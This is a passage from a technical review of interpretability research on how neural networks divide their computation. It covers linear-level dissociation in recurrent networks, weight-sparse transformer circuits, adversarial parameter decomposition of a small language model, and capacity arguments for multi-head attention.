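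With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the modules became completely independent in two of the three environments. In the third, the agent had to go to one of two keys, and both modules continued to use the input that identified the right key because both needed it. So sparsity removes connections the network doesn't need, but it does not separate tasks that need the same information.

### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

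All these methods look for modules among neurons or individual weights. The study of recurrent networks by Saha and colleagues, introduced earlier, also searches for modules that no such division could reveal. They distinguish three levels at which two functions can separate:

- **Neuron level:** the functions use different neurons.
- **Orthogonal level:** they use different directions after a rotation of the axes.
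- **Linear level:** they use different directions after a more general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space but must be reversible.

Suppose two neurons carry quantities a and b, which two tasks need. If the neurons' activations are (a, b), removing one neuron removes one quantity. If the activations are (a + b, a − b), removing either neuron damages both quantities, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts a on one axis and b on the other. If the activations are (a + b, b), the directions for a and b are not at right angles, so no rotation can separate them. A general linear map can separate them by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives (a, b).

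To find such directions in a trained network, Saha and colleagues learn a map that divides the activations into three parts: one for each task and a residual for everything else. Each task's part must contain enough information to produce the right answers for that task. They then run the network again, setting one part to zero at every time step and mapping the result back to the original neurons. The dissociation index is

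smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − larger of the two unintended drops

or zero if this is negative.

In the tanh networks, searching for the best division of the neurons raised the score only from 0.00 to 0.08. Rotation reached 0.37 and a general linear map reached 0.47, so those scores depended on mixing neurons and not only on dividing them up better. In the softplus networks, rotation raised the score from 0.59 to 0.73, and a general linear map raised it to 0.70.

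The softplus and tanh networks both learned the same tasks to more than 95% accuracy. But by one measure of how much each neuron's activity varied in the two tasks, 74% of neurons specialised in one task with softplus, and only 30% with tanh. The activation function therefore seems to affect whether modules line up with neurons, probably because a softplus neuron can stay close to zero throughout a task it isn't needed for. Tanh has no natural "off" range like this because it is symmetric around zero.

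### Whether the search creates the separation

A map trained to separate two functions might create the separation it appears to find. Saha and colleagues tested this on ten tanh networks that received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which to report. Ablating neurons or rotated directions produced almost no dissociation between the two tasks, but ablating directions found by a general linear map did. The table shows accuracy after each ablation.

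| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing is right half the time, so the highest possible index here is about 0.37, which makes the result stronger than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1. But removing the residual lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so the two functions also depend on something they share.

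The controls address different versions of the objection. Random maps that stretched the space as much as the learned ones had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. This shows that flexibility alone isn't enough to produce a dissociation, but the random maps weren't optimised for anything. Saha and colleagues therefore also trained maps on shuffled answers, which gave an index of 0.01. This rules out the possibility that optimisation produces a dissociation whatever the labels are, although shuffled answers contain no real pattern for training to find.

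The best control used real tasks that overlap. One pair consisted of comparing two stimuli and making the same comparison after a delay. Another added a cue for which stimuli to compare. The index never exceeded about 0.05 for these pairs, even with the most favourable settings. Searching with the same freedom on tasks with real answers therefore did not produce a high index when the tasks shared their main computation.

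These controls make it unlikely that the dissociations are artifacts of the maps. But separation at the linear level still requires much less of a network than dedicated neurons do, because a general linear map can give any two directions separate axes as long as they don't coincide. The ablations add evidence that the network's own computation depends on those directions separately.

The same study reports no such ablations for its vision and language models. For images, the researchers trained one part of the representation to group pictures by content and another to group them by artistic style. They then found each test image's nearest neighbours in both parts. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style part were 16 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content part. The ratio was about 7 with rotations and 1.1 when the method could only divide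 up the neurons. Most of the other vision models showed a similar pattern, but the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, did not separate style well.

For language, the two parts represented meaning and grammar. Saha and colleagues tested whether a sentence's neighbours were paraphrases or sentences with the same structure but different words. General linear maps and rotations again separated meaning from grammar much better than dividing up the neurons did. They note that some of the success with meaning may come from paraphrases that repeat the same words.

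Retrieval shows that information is present in a part of the representation, but not that the model uses it. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction explained 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Saha and colleagues accept that the vision and language results need behavioural tests, such as removing the content part and checking whether a model can still judge texture but not recognise objects.

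### Transformers with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested a much stricter form of sparsity in language models. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in their sparsest models only about one in a thousand was not zero. Unlike the arithmetic networks, these models had no separate outputs for different tasks and learned only to predict the next token.

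The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few parts as possible while reaching a target accuracy, and they replaced every other part with its average value. The parts were single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single points where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each connection between parts was one nonzero weight.

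At the same accuracy on these tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. The first MLP block produces two signals at the opening quotation mark, one that is positive for either kind of mark and one that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

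A second circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head converts this average into a yes-or-no answer about whether the list is nested. If so, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. Gao and colleagues confirmed this and found the same weakness in dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is good evidence for their explanation, because they derived it from the circuit before testing it on the full model. But they studied only three circuits in this detail, and chose them because they looked simple.

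For a model with a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes its circuits clearer but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but adds more weights that are zero. Gao and colleagues call these sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the best models. They also had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small. They have begun training sparse models to imitate the internal activations of existing dense ones, but describe the results as preliminary.

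Circuits can also be small and still overlap. The main comparison counts the connections each task needs, but doesn't test whether removing one task's circuit leaves the other tasks intact. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine. Only some parts of the circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data.

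The modules in these models do not coincide with blocks either. The string circuit uses two neurons from one MLP block, and one key channel and one value channel from an attention head many layers later. Sparse training makes a function easier to isolate, but the isolated part is a thin path through several blocks.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Extending this approach to dense models would require a better way to divide up their weights. One candidate is parameter subcomponents, which are simple pieces that add up to a weight matrix.

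## One language model taken apart by its weights

Most of the studies so far started from a unit, such as a head or a neuron, and then looked for its function. Parameter decomposition instead divides a model's weights into pieces according to what is needed to process each input. Researchers can then check whether those pieces fit inside single heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a small but complete language model.

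The method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). Researchers had used these earlier methods mainly on toy models. Parameter decomposition had recovered the induction heads of a toy transformer, for example, but nobody had decomposed a whole language model.

### A weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces

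VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, the parameter subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c, as in the singular value decomposition that Ahmad and colleagues used. But in VPD the directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so VPD can in principle separate mechanisms in superposition.

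A subcomponent can also span several heads. The model stores the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same for keys, values and outputs, so a single rank-one piece of the large query matrix can contribute to every head's query.

Since there are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
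- On any input, the model needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing the others, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

To estimate which subcomponents the model needs, they train a second network alongside the decomposition. From the model's activations, it gives every subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each token position. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask:

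m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, so the subcomponent always stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent may be present, absent or anything in between.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties. In the table, D is the KL divergence, which measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from the original model's, and n_c is the total of g^p for subcomponent c over a batch of text.

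| Requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Adding up to the weights | Squared size of W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ |
| Few needed at a time | Σ g^p over all subcomponents and positions |
| Others removable | D with random values of r |
| Others removable | D with the most damaging values of r that a search can find |
| Simplicity | Σ_c n_c log₂(1 + n_c) |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the second penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

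The simplicity penalty separates unrelated functions that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. Suppose a subcomponent has two such functions, and the model needs each at four positions in a batch. The simplicity penalty is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, if the functions share one subcomponent, and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19, if each has its own. The second penalty is 8 in both cases, so it doesn't favour splitting them.

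### Why the combinations matter

The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, where most of the core team works, uses the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. If a prompt doesn't need this fact, removing it from the weights shouldn't change the output.

Testing this for each subcomponent separately isn't enough, because subcomponents can interact. Two of them may be redundant, so that either alone can produce the right answer, or they may cancel each other, so that the answer is right only if both are present or both are absent.

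| Parts removed | Redundant parts | Cancelling parts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | right | right |
| A only | right | wrong |
| B only | right | wrong |
| Both | wrong | right |

If researchers remove one part at a time, two redundant parts will each look unnecessary. If they instead remove all the seemingly unnecessary parts at once, they can wrongly count two parts that cancel each other out as unnecessary, as Bushnaq and colleagues describe. Testing every combination catches both mistakes, because researchers must then keep both cancelling parts and at least one redundant part. It doesn't determine which redundant part to keep, so a decomposition could still leave out something like a backup head.

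The stricter test also rules out decompositions that contain one made-up component for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Keeping only the right component would give perfect predictions without revealing anything about the model. But if components for other texts can also be present, they interfere and the predictions fail.

With thousands of subcomponents, there are too many combinations to try them all. SPD sampled values of r at random, which rarely finds the worst case. VPD adds an adversarial search, which uses gradients to find values of r that change the output as much as possible.

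### Ten thousand subcomponents, 205 at a time

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads and an MLP block. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 weight matrices in these layers, which contain about 28 million parameters, and left out the embeddings.

The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 stayed in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position, about 2% of those in use. Many had a recognisable role. For example, one subcomponent of the attention key weights was important on newlines and end-of-text markers, and one subcomponent of the value weights was important on conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

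The researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, and the number in use stayed roughly constant. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available, partly because larger transcoders split one feature into several. The size of the VPD decomposition therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings.

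### Previous-token attention across several heads

To see how a subcomponent can belong to several heads, we can split its output vector u_c into six parts, one for each head. Head h's attention score from position i to position j is then

s^h_ij = Σ_c Σ_c′ (v_c · x_i) (u_c^h · u_c′^h) (v_c′ · x_j)

where c runs over query subcomponents and c′ over key subcomponents. The outer factors, which show how strongly the two tokens activate the pair, are the same for every head. Only the middle factor differs. If it is 6 in one head and 1 in another, the same pair of subcomponents affects the first head's score six times as much. In this model, the middle factor also depends on the distance between the tokens, because the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys.

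Bushnaq and colleagues focused on layer 1, the second of the model's four layers. Its head 1 looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that token.

One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent seem to produce the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that show it. Both were important at more than 96% of positions. They raised attention scores most at short distances, in head 1 and in other heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong, while ablating other query subcomponents made no visible difference. Removing only this pair's contribution to the scores had a similar effect, which is more specific evidence because the query subcomponent also pairs with other key subcomponents.

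These results show that one part of the weights drives similar attention in several heads, but they don't show that the heads depend on each other. If two heads read the same direction at the same positions, VPD can represent both with one subcomponent, and its penalties favour that solution. Two heads that work independently could therefore appear as one computation.

The same query subcomponent forms another pair with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and newlines. This pair also affects most heads, so they share a way of detecting boundaries, but they use it at different distances. Heads 0 and 5 attend to such tokens a few positions back, while head 4 attends to them much further back.

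A third behaviour is much closer to the usual picture of a specialised head. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is". Their effect is strongest in head 3, with a little in head 5 and almost none elsewhere. The detector is imprecise and often attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Head 3 also takes some part in previous-token attention, so it isn't dedicated to detecting these phrases.

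### Shared work or several copies

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the OV circuits of five heads that attend to the same token to see whether the heads all copy the same information.

For each head, they computed two matrices:

M_read = W_OVᵀ W_OV and M_write = W_OV W_OVᵀ

The first describes the directions the head reads and how strongly it reads them, and the second does the same for writing. They then measured the cosine similarity between the heads' matrices, which is 1 if two heads use the same directions with the same relative strengths and 0 if they have none in common. Two random heads of this size would score about

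d_head / (d_model + d_head + 1) = 128 / 897 ≈ 0.14

The main comparison gave more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary a lot, and used a random baseline recalculated to match.

The heads involved in previous-token attention are not close copies, because the directions they read from overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly less, and the directions they write to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that spreading the behaviour across heads lets the layer move more information than one head could. A single head can read at most 128 of the 768 dimensions, while five can read up to 640.

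They describe these effects as weak. Random heads would also pass the comparison test, so it can rule out duplicate heads but can't show that training divided the information between heads. A stronger test would remove what one head copies and check whether the others make up for the loss.

The evidence that heads share computation beyond these examples is also weak. Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have nonzero weights in every head, but a subcomponent spans all the heads by default, and some of its weights may have little effect. Bushnaq and colleagues call the weight norms "weak evidence" that a computation is distributed.

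### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to trace a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, first without an adversarial search and then with one.

Without the search, keeping only six subcomponents was enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", through the first MLP block and the last attention layer. The other two, in a later MLP block, respond to the verb and favour a pronoun after it. But when the search could restore any combination of the other subcomponents, it could push the probability below 0.0005.

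With the adversarial search, the set grew to 150 subcomponents. The search could still lower the probability to 0.443, so the set was incomplete.

The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they leave out whatever stops other parts of the model from producing different answers. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many published circuits probably have the same problem, because researchers usually test them with the rest of the model removed. GPT-2's name-picking circuit, which could outperform the full model when isolated, fits this criticism. A small circuit can still correctly identify what is enough to produce a behaviour, but it is misleading when researchers treat it as a list of everything that affects the behaviour.

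### How far to trust the decomposition

Together, the subcomponents reproduce the original model almost exactly, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. With only the supposedly necessary ones, those of nonzero importance, the loss rises to 2.94, and the correct token gets about 20% less probability on a geometric average. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the 205 subcomponents per position leave out a substantial part of what it learned.

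The decomposition also fails its strictest test. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents therefore have a large effect on the model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every search. Suppose 100 unused subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.05, half of them up and half down. The shifts cancel if all 100 are present, but removing only the 50 negative ones raises the logit by 2.5. A search can find this combination even though it would almost never arise otherwise. To make such combinations harder to find, their evaluation applies the same values of r across a whole batch. They say they have no fully satisfying answer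 to how much robustness is enough, though they expect better methods could achieve much more robustness.

Repeating the decomposition from different random starting points also gave different subcomponents. The average cosine similarity between each subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The reading and writing directions matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally good ways to divide up the same weights. If so, a particular query–key pair is a useful description of previous-token attention, but not necessarily the only correct one.

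Another concern is that the short list of subcomponents for each token depends on a network that nobody has interpreted. This network estimates causal importance and, based on the dimensions the researchers list, has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It's also unclear how the method would perform on models thousands of times larger.

A reader commenting on the team's announcement, *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, raised a different worry. VPD favours subcomponents that matter on few tokens, but a model's most important mechanisms may be active on many. VPD did find one mechanism that is almost always active, the previous-token pair, but that doesn't show it would separate several such mechanisms from one another.

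Editing gives some independent evidence that the subcomponents are real. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in an MLP block that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". When they changed its writing direction to favour "o", the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional fine-tuning method achieved this with fewer side effects than the manual edit when trained on 947 examples, but disturbed unrelated text more when trained on only ten. The researchers deliberately chose an easy case, since the model had only a few subcomponents for emoticons.

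A later hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, used the same model and decomposition. Fine-tuning a single subcomponent associated only with German worked better than fine-tuning a wider set. The result is encouraging, but one informal case study can't show how often subcomponents allow such precise changes.

### Other evidence for attention superposition

Researchers often use "attention superposition" for any computation spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for cases where the number of computations spread over a layer's heads exceeds the number of heads. The three behaviours they studied in layer 1 are too few to show that the layer meets this stricter definition.

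He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for attention superposition with a different method. They trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Each replacement had 500 to 1,000 times as many heads as the original layer, but each head could write in only one direction. Only 64 or 128 heads were active at a time.

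About 25% of the functions these small heads learned were spread over several of the original heads. One such function was continuing repeated phrases that contain "you", to which two original induction heads contributed almost equally. But He and colleagues note that single heads mostly carry out induction, and they ask why some functions are confined to one head while others are spread over several.

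The 25% figure suggests less sharing than the subcomponents' weights do, but the two methods have different biases. VPD can merge similar work in different heads into one subcomponent. He and colleagues' replacement is a new network that only has to imitate the layer's output, so it may divide the work differently from the original layer. Neither method gives a reliable estimate of how much computation real heads share.

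Studies of smaller models also disagree. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examined second-layer heads that seemed to do the same thing on average, each with about 80% of its attention on the correct token. But on individual sequences their attention patterns differed, and their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects. The study presents this as preliminary evidence of superposition. An earlier study of induction heads, *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found that the heads' effects were additive.

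Whether heads specialise may partly depend on how many there are. In a simple setting, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained attention models to solve several regression tasks from examples in the input. With two heads available per task, each task got its own dedicated pair, but with only three heads for two tasks, all three contributed to both.

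## How many token relations one attention layer can hold

Adler (2025) argues in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* that having many heads in a layer is useful even when every token needs to attend to only one other. The layer's weights must encode which token goes with which, and several narrow heads can encode more of these relations than one wide head. This reason is separate from a common explanation for having many heads, which is that a token may need to attend to several others at once.

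### Recovering a graph from the tokens present

Adler calls the task relational graph recognition. There are m tokens and m′ relations, each an arrow from one token to another, such as from "France" to "Paris". The relations stay the same in every text. A text can contain any selection of the tokens, and the layer must find every arrow between two tokens that are present. For example, the layer must link "France" to "Paris" in a text that contains "France", "Paris" and "Tokyo", but must not link "France" to anything if "Paris" is missing.

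Most of the analysis concerns permutation graphs, in which each token must attend to exactly one target and is the target of exactly one token. The number of relations therefore equals the number of tokens.

The model keeps only the QK circuits, on the grounds that a head that attends to the wrong token can't make up for it by copying well. Each head computes a score for every pair of tokens. The layer takes the largest score across heads and reports a relation if it exceeds a fixed threshold. The budget is the total key dimension:

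D_K = number of heads × d_head

In GPT-2 small, D_K is 12 × 64 = 768. Across all heads, the query matrices have d_model × D_K entries in total, and so do the key matrices. Splitting the same D_K among more heads therefore doesn't change the number of weights.

### Counting the possible graphs

A layer can't encode more graphs than its weights have settings. If each weight holds b bits, the query and key matrices hold 2 × b × d_model × D_K bits. There are m(m − 1) possible arrows, and each way of choosing m′ of them is a different graph, which needs different weights. So a layer that can encode any such graph must satisfy

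2 b d_model D_K ≥ log₂ (number of ways to choose m′ of m(m − 1) arrows)

This count leaves out the few bits in the threshold. The right-hand side is roughly m′ log₂(m²/m′), so D_K must grow at least in proportion to (m′/d_model) × log(m²/m′). For a permutation graph, this is (m/d_model) × log m. A larger residual stream lowers the requirement because each unit of D_K then adds more weights.

Adler proves the same growth rate for weights of unlimited precision, provided that every score clears the threshold by a fixed margin and that the weights and embeddings have limited size. Both arguments take the embeddings as given. A model that could adapt its embeddings to the relations might encode part of the information in them.

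The bound depends only on D_K, so it is the same for one wide head and for many narrow ones. The argument for using many heads is that they can get closer to the bound.

### A separate set of tokens for each head

If every token had its own dimension, one head would be enough to hold all the relations. Each token can be given a random signature of d_head entries, each +1 or −1. W_K maps a token to its own signature, and W_Q maps it to its target's signature. A token and its target then score d_head, because every entry matches. For any other pair, the matches and mismatches mostly cancel, so the score is typically about √d_head in magnitude. With d_head = 64, the right pair scores 64 and a typical wrong pair scores about 8 in magnitude. To keep every wrong pair below the threshold, d_head only has to grow with log m.

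With fewer dimensions than tokens, the embeddings overlap. Adler gives each token a random vector of length one, and two such vectors typically overlap by 1/√d_model. A head can then no longer look up one signature cleanly. Its query is the right signature plus a small amount of every other signature it covers, and its keys have the same problem. If the head covers B tokens, the unwanted part is about √(B/d_model) times as long as the signature. Where the unwanted part of a query meets the unwanted part of a key, the score gains noise of about

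(B/d_model) × √d_head

compared with a signal of d_head. To keep the noise below a fixed fraction of the signal for all pairs at once, the head needs a width of at least

d_head ≥ c × (B/d_model)² × log m

for some constant c.

A single head must cover all m tokens, so its width has to be about (m/d_model)² × log m. Adler uses m/d_model heads and gives each one d_model source tokens and their targets. B/d_model is then 1, so each head needs a width of only about log m. The total width is about (m/d_model) × log m, which is smaller than the single head's by a factor of m/d_model. The multi-head version matches the counting bound up to a constant, as long as d_model is at least some multiple of log m.

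Any division of the tokens into groups of this size works, so the tokens a head covers need not have anything in common. The construction also extends to other graphs by dividing the relations into groups in which no token is a source twice or a target twice, and giving each group a head. It needs about m′/d_model heads, plus at most the largest number of relations that lead from or to any one token.

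Adler points out that the comparison covers only single heads built from signatures in this way, and doesn't rule out a better design. For example, a single head's QK matrix can be an associative memory like the one Nichani and colleagues used for facts, with interference of about √m/d_model. If the head's width is d_model, it can hold close to d_model² relations, ignoring logarithms. Near that limit, the construction with many heads also needs a D_K of about d_model, so it no longer has an advantage over the single head.

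Beyond that limit, making the single head wider doesn't help, because its scores depend only on W_QK, which has d_model² entries however wide the head is. With several heads, each head has its own W_QK.

### Why the scores must not simply add up

All of this requires the layer to keep the heads' scores apart. If it added them, the total for a pair of tokens would be

q¹ · k¹ + q² · k² + … = [q¹, q², …] · [k¹, k², …]

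which is the score of one head of width D_K. The noise from every head would then affect every decision. Suppose each of eight heads gives an unrelated pair a random score of about 4 in size. The sum is typically about 4 × √8 ≈ 11 in size, while the largest of the eight is typically about 6. If a correct pair scores 16, taking the largest leaves a much safer gap.

Softmax also keeps heads separate, because each head normalises its own scores. Adler cites GPT-2 training experiments in which researchers merged the heads, down to one, without changing the model's width. Merging improved a version of attention without softmax but harmed the standard version.

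For softmax attention on permutation graphs, Adler proves that a D_K of about (m/d_model) × (log m)² is enough. The extra logarithm arises because standard attention divides the scores by √d_head, so a head must be wider for the right token to receive most of the attention. A single head of the same design needs a D_K larger by a factor of at least about (m/d_model)/log m, so the advantage of using many heads is smaller than before. The proof also requires texts that are long compared with the number of heads, because heads that don't cover a token spread its attention almost evenly, and in a short text these small shares could add up to a false match.

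### 256 tokens in 32 dimensions

Suppose there are 256 tokens with one target each, and d_model is 32. The construction uses 256/32 = 8 heads, each covering 32 source tokens. Since log₂ 256 = 8, the total (m/d_model) × log₂ m is 8 × 8 = 64, ignoring constant factors.

A single head built from signatures would need eight times as much width, or 512. But its QK matrix has only 32 rows and columns, so any width beyond 32 is useless. The associative memory doesn't work here either, because its interference is √256/32 = 0.5, compared with a signal of 1.

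The counting bound is much less demanding. There are about 2^1684 ways to assign the targets, and the layer has 64 query and key weights for each unit of D_K, so D_K must be at least 27 at one bit per weight but only 2 at 16 bits per weight. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how D_K grows than how large it must be.

To measure the requirement, Adler trained layers of this kind with 64 to 512 tokens and 16 to 64 dimensions. The test was an F1 score of at least 0.99, where F1 penalises both missed and false relations and a perfect score is 1. The smallest sufficient budget followed

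D_K ≈ 1.19 × m log m / d_model

For 256 tokens in 32 dimensions, this gives 76 with a base-2 logarithm and 53 with a natural logarithm. Adler doesn't state the base for this formula, but base 2 fits the reported head widths better. With 512 tokens in 32 dimensions, the best heads had a width of 9. The number of heads was always a power of two, so D_K must have been a value such as 72, 144 or 288. Adler also fitted the formula without three cases in which 16 dimensions were too few for the theory to apply, which gave a coefficient of 0.966 and explained 99.2% of the variance. For 512 tokens in 32 dimensions, this version predicts 139 with base 2 and 96 with the natural logarithm, and only 139 is close to a possible value.

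With 256 tokens in 32 dimensions, the best heads were 16 dimensions wide. The refitted formula predicts a D_K of 62, so the trained layer probably had four heads and a D_K of 64. If so, it used half as many heads as the construction, and its 4,096 query and key weights encoded about 0.4 bits each.

### What trained layers achieved

Each of these runs used a fixed random set of relations and fixed random embeddings. Adler trained only the query and key matrices and the threshold, on texts of 16 tokens. Performance rose sharply over a narrow range of D_K. The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to m/d_model, while the best width stayed between 5 and 24. A single head often failed to reach 0.99 at any width tested, including with 256 tokens in 32 dimensions.

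Further runs kept m/d_model at 8 while scaling from 128 tokens in 16 dimensions to 4,096 tokens in 512 dimensions. D_K grew only slowly, roughly matching the predicted logarithmic growth once there were at least 512 tokens.

Adler also tested graphs with up to 16 relations per token, using 128 tokens and 32 dimensions. The required budget was about 0.46 × (m′/d_model) × log₂ m, where m′ is the number of relations, so each relation needed less of the budget than the coefficient of 1.19 implies. This may be because choosing many relations from a limited set takes fewer bits per relation. In the counting bound, the logarithm log₂(m²/m′) falls from 7 with one relation per token to 3 with 16.

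Several heads still did better than one when Adler added softmax and a value channel. The most realistic experiment used a full transformer layer, with an MLP block of only 16 neurons and GPT-2's frozen 768-dimensional token embeddings. The layer had to learn a partner for each of 6,144 tokens. Each text contained 16 pairs of tokens followed by a query token. The layer had to recall the query's partner, find the pair containing it, and output the other member of that pair. If the partner of "red" is "chair" and one pair is "chair" and "river", the answer to "red" is "river". Each pair occupied a single position, so the layer never needed to attend to two positions at once.

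With several heads, accuracy rose steadily with D_K, and the best head counts came close to perfect accuracy at 512. Four or eight heads usually worked best, though eight were too many when D_K was only 64. A single head never did much better than 81%, and at widths of 256 or more, a substantial fraction of its runs collapsed to near-zero accuracy.

The collapsed runs suggest that training was at least part of the single head's problem. If the embeddings were random, an associative memory with 768 dimensions would have interference of only √6144/768 ≈ 0.1, so one head of full width could hold all the relations. This comparison is rough, because GPT-2's embeddings are not random and the widest head tested had a width of 512. Still, the experiment's evidence that layers with several heads learn the task more reliably is stronger than its evidence that one head cannot represent it.

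Adler also suggests that deployed models have more heads than they need for their commonly used relations, which would fit the finding that researchers can prune many heads. Nobody has counted the relations in a large model, so this remains a conjecture.

### One head cannot compute XOR for a linear readout

Adler's theorems concern where heads attend. Other theorems limit what a simple readout can learn from the heads' outputs, however wide and precise the heads are.

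The smallest example is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Hsu and Xu credit the following argument to Viswanathan. Suppose a head gives the token 0 an attention weight of α₀ before normalisation and copies the vector v₀ from it, and does the same for the token 1 with α₁ and v₁. Its output is then

- v₀ for the input (0, 0)
- v₁ for the input (1, 1)
- (α₀v₀ + α₁v₁) / (α₀ + α₁) for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0)

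The last output is a weighted average of v₀ and v₁, so it lies on the line segment between them. A linear readout divides the space into two halves with a flat boundary. To compute XOR, it must put v₀ and v₁ in the same half, because both come from inputs whose XOR is 0. But then the whole segment lies in that half, including the point where the answer should be 1. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the output still lies on the segment between v₀ and v₁.

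Two heads are enough. Each head outputs the share of its attention that goes to the token 1. Head A gives each 1 nine times the weight of each 0, and head B gives each 0 nine times the weight of each 1.

| Input | Head A (OR) | Head B (AND) | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Head A approximates OR, which is 1 if at least one bit is 1, and head B approximates AND, which is 1 only if both are. A linear readout can compute XOR by subtracting B's output from A's and comparing the result with 0.4. The two heads have different and recognisable functions, but neither computes XOR alone.

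The limit also holds only for a linear readout. If one head attends equally to both tokens, its output t is 0, 0.5 or 1. Since t(1 − t) is 0.25 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal, a readout that can multiply can tell whether they differ from that head alone.

### Minimum and maximum

Finding both the smallest and the largest number in a list creates a similar conflict, because the two tasks favour opposite attention patterns. A head reveals the minimum best by giving more weight to small numbers, so that many large numbers don't obscure one small one, and the maximum best by giving more weight to large numbers. As described earlier, Hsu and Xu prove that two heads can handle both tasks efficiently and that one head cannot.

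Suppose the lists have n numbers between 1 and M. The head's value vectors have d dimensions, p binary places after the point and a length of at most ℓ. If linear classifiers can read both the minimum and the maximum from a single head, then

d × (1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min(1 + √(M − 1), (n − 1)/2)

with both terms on the right rounded down.

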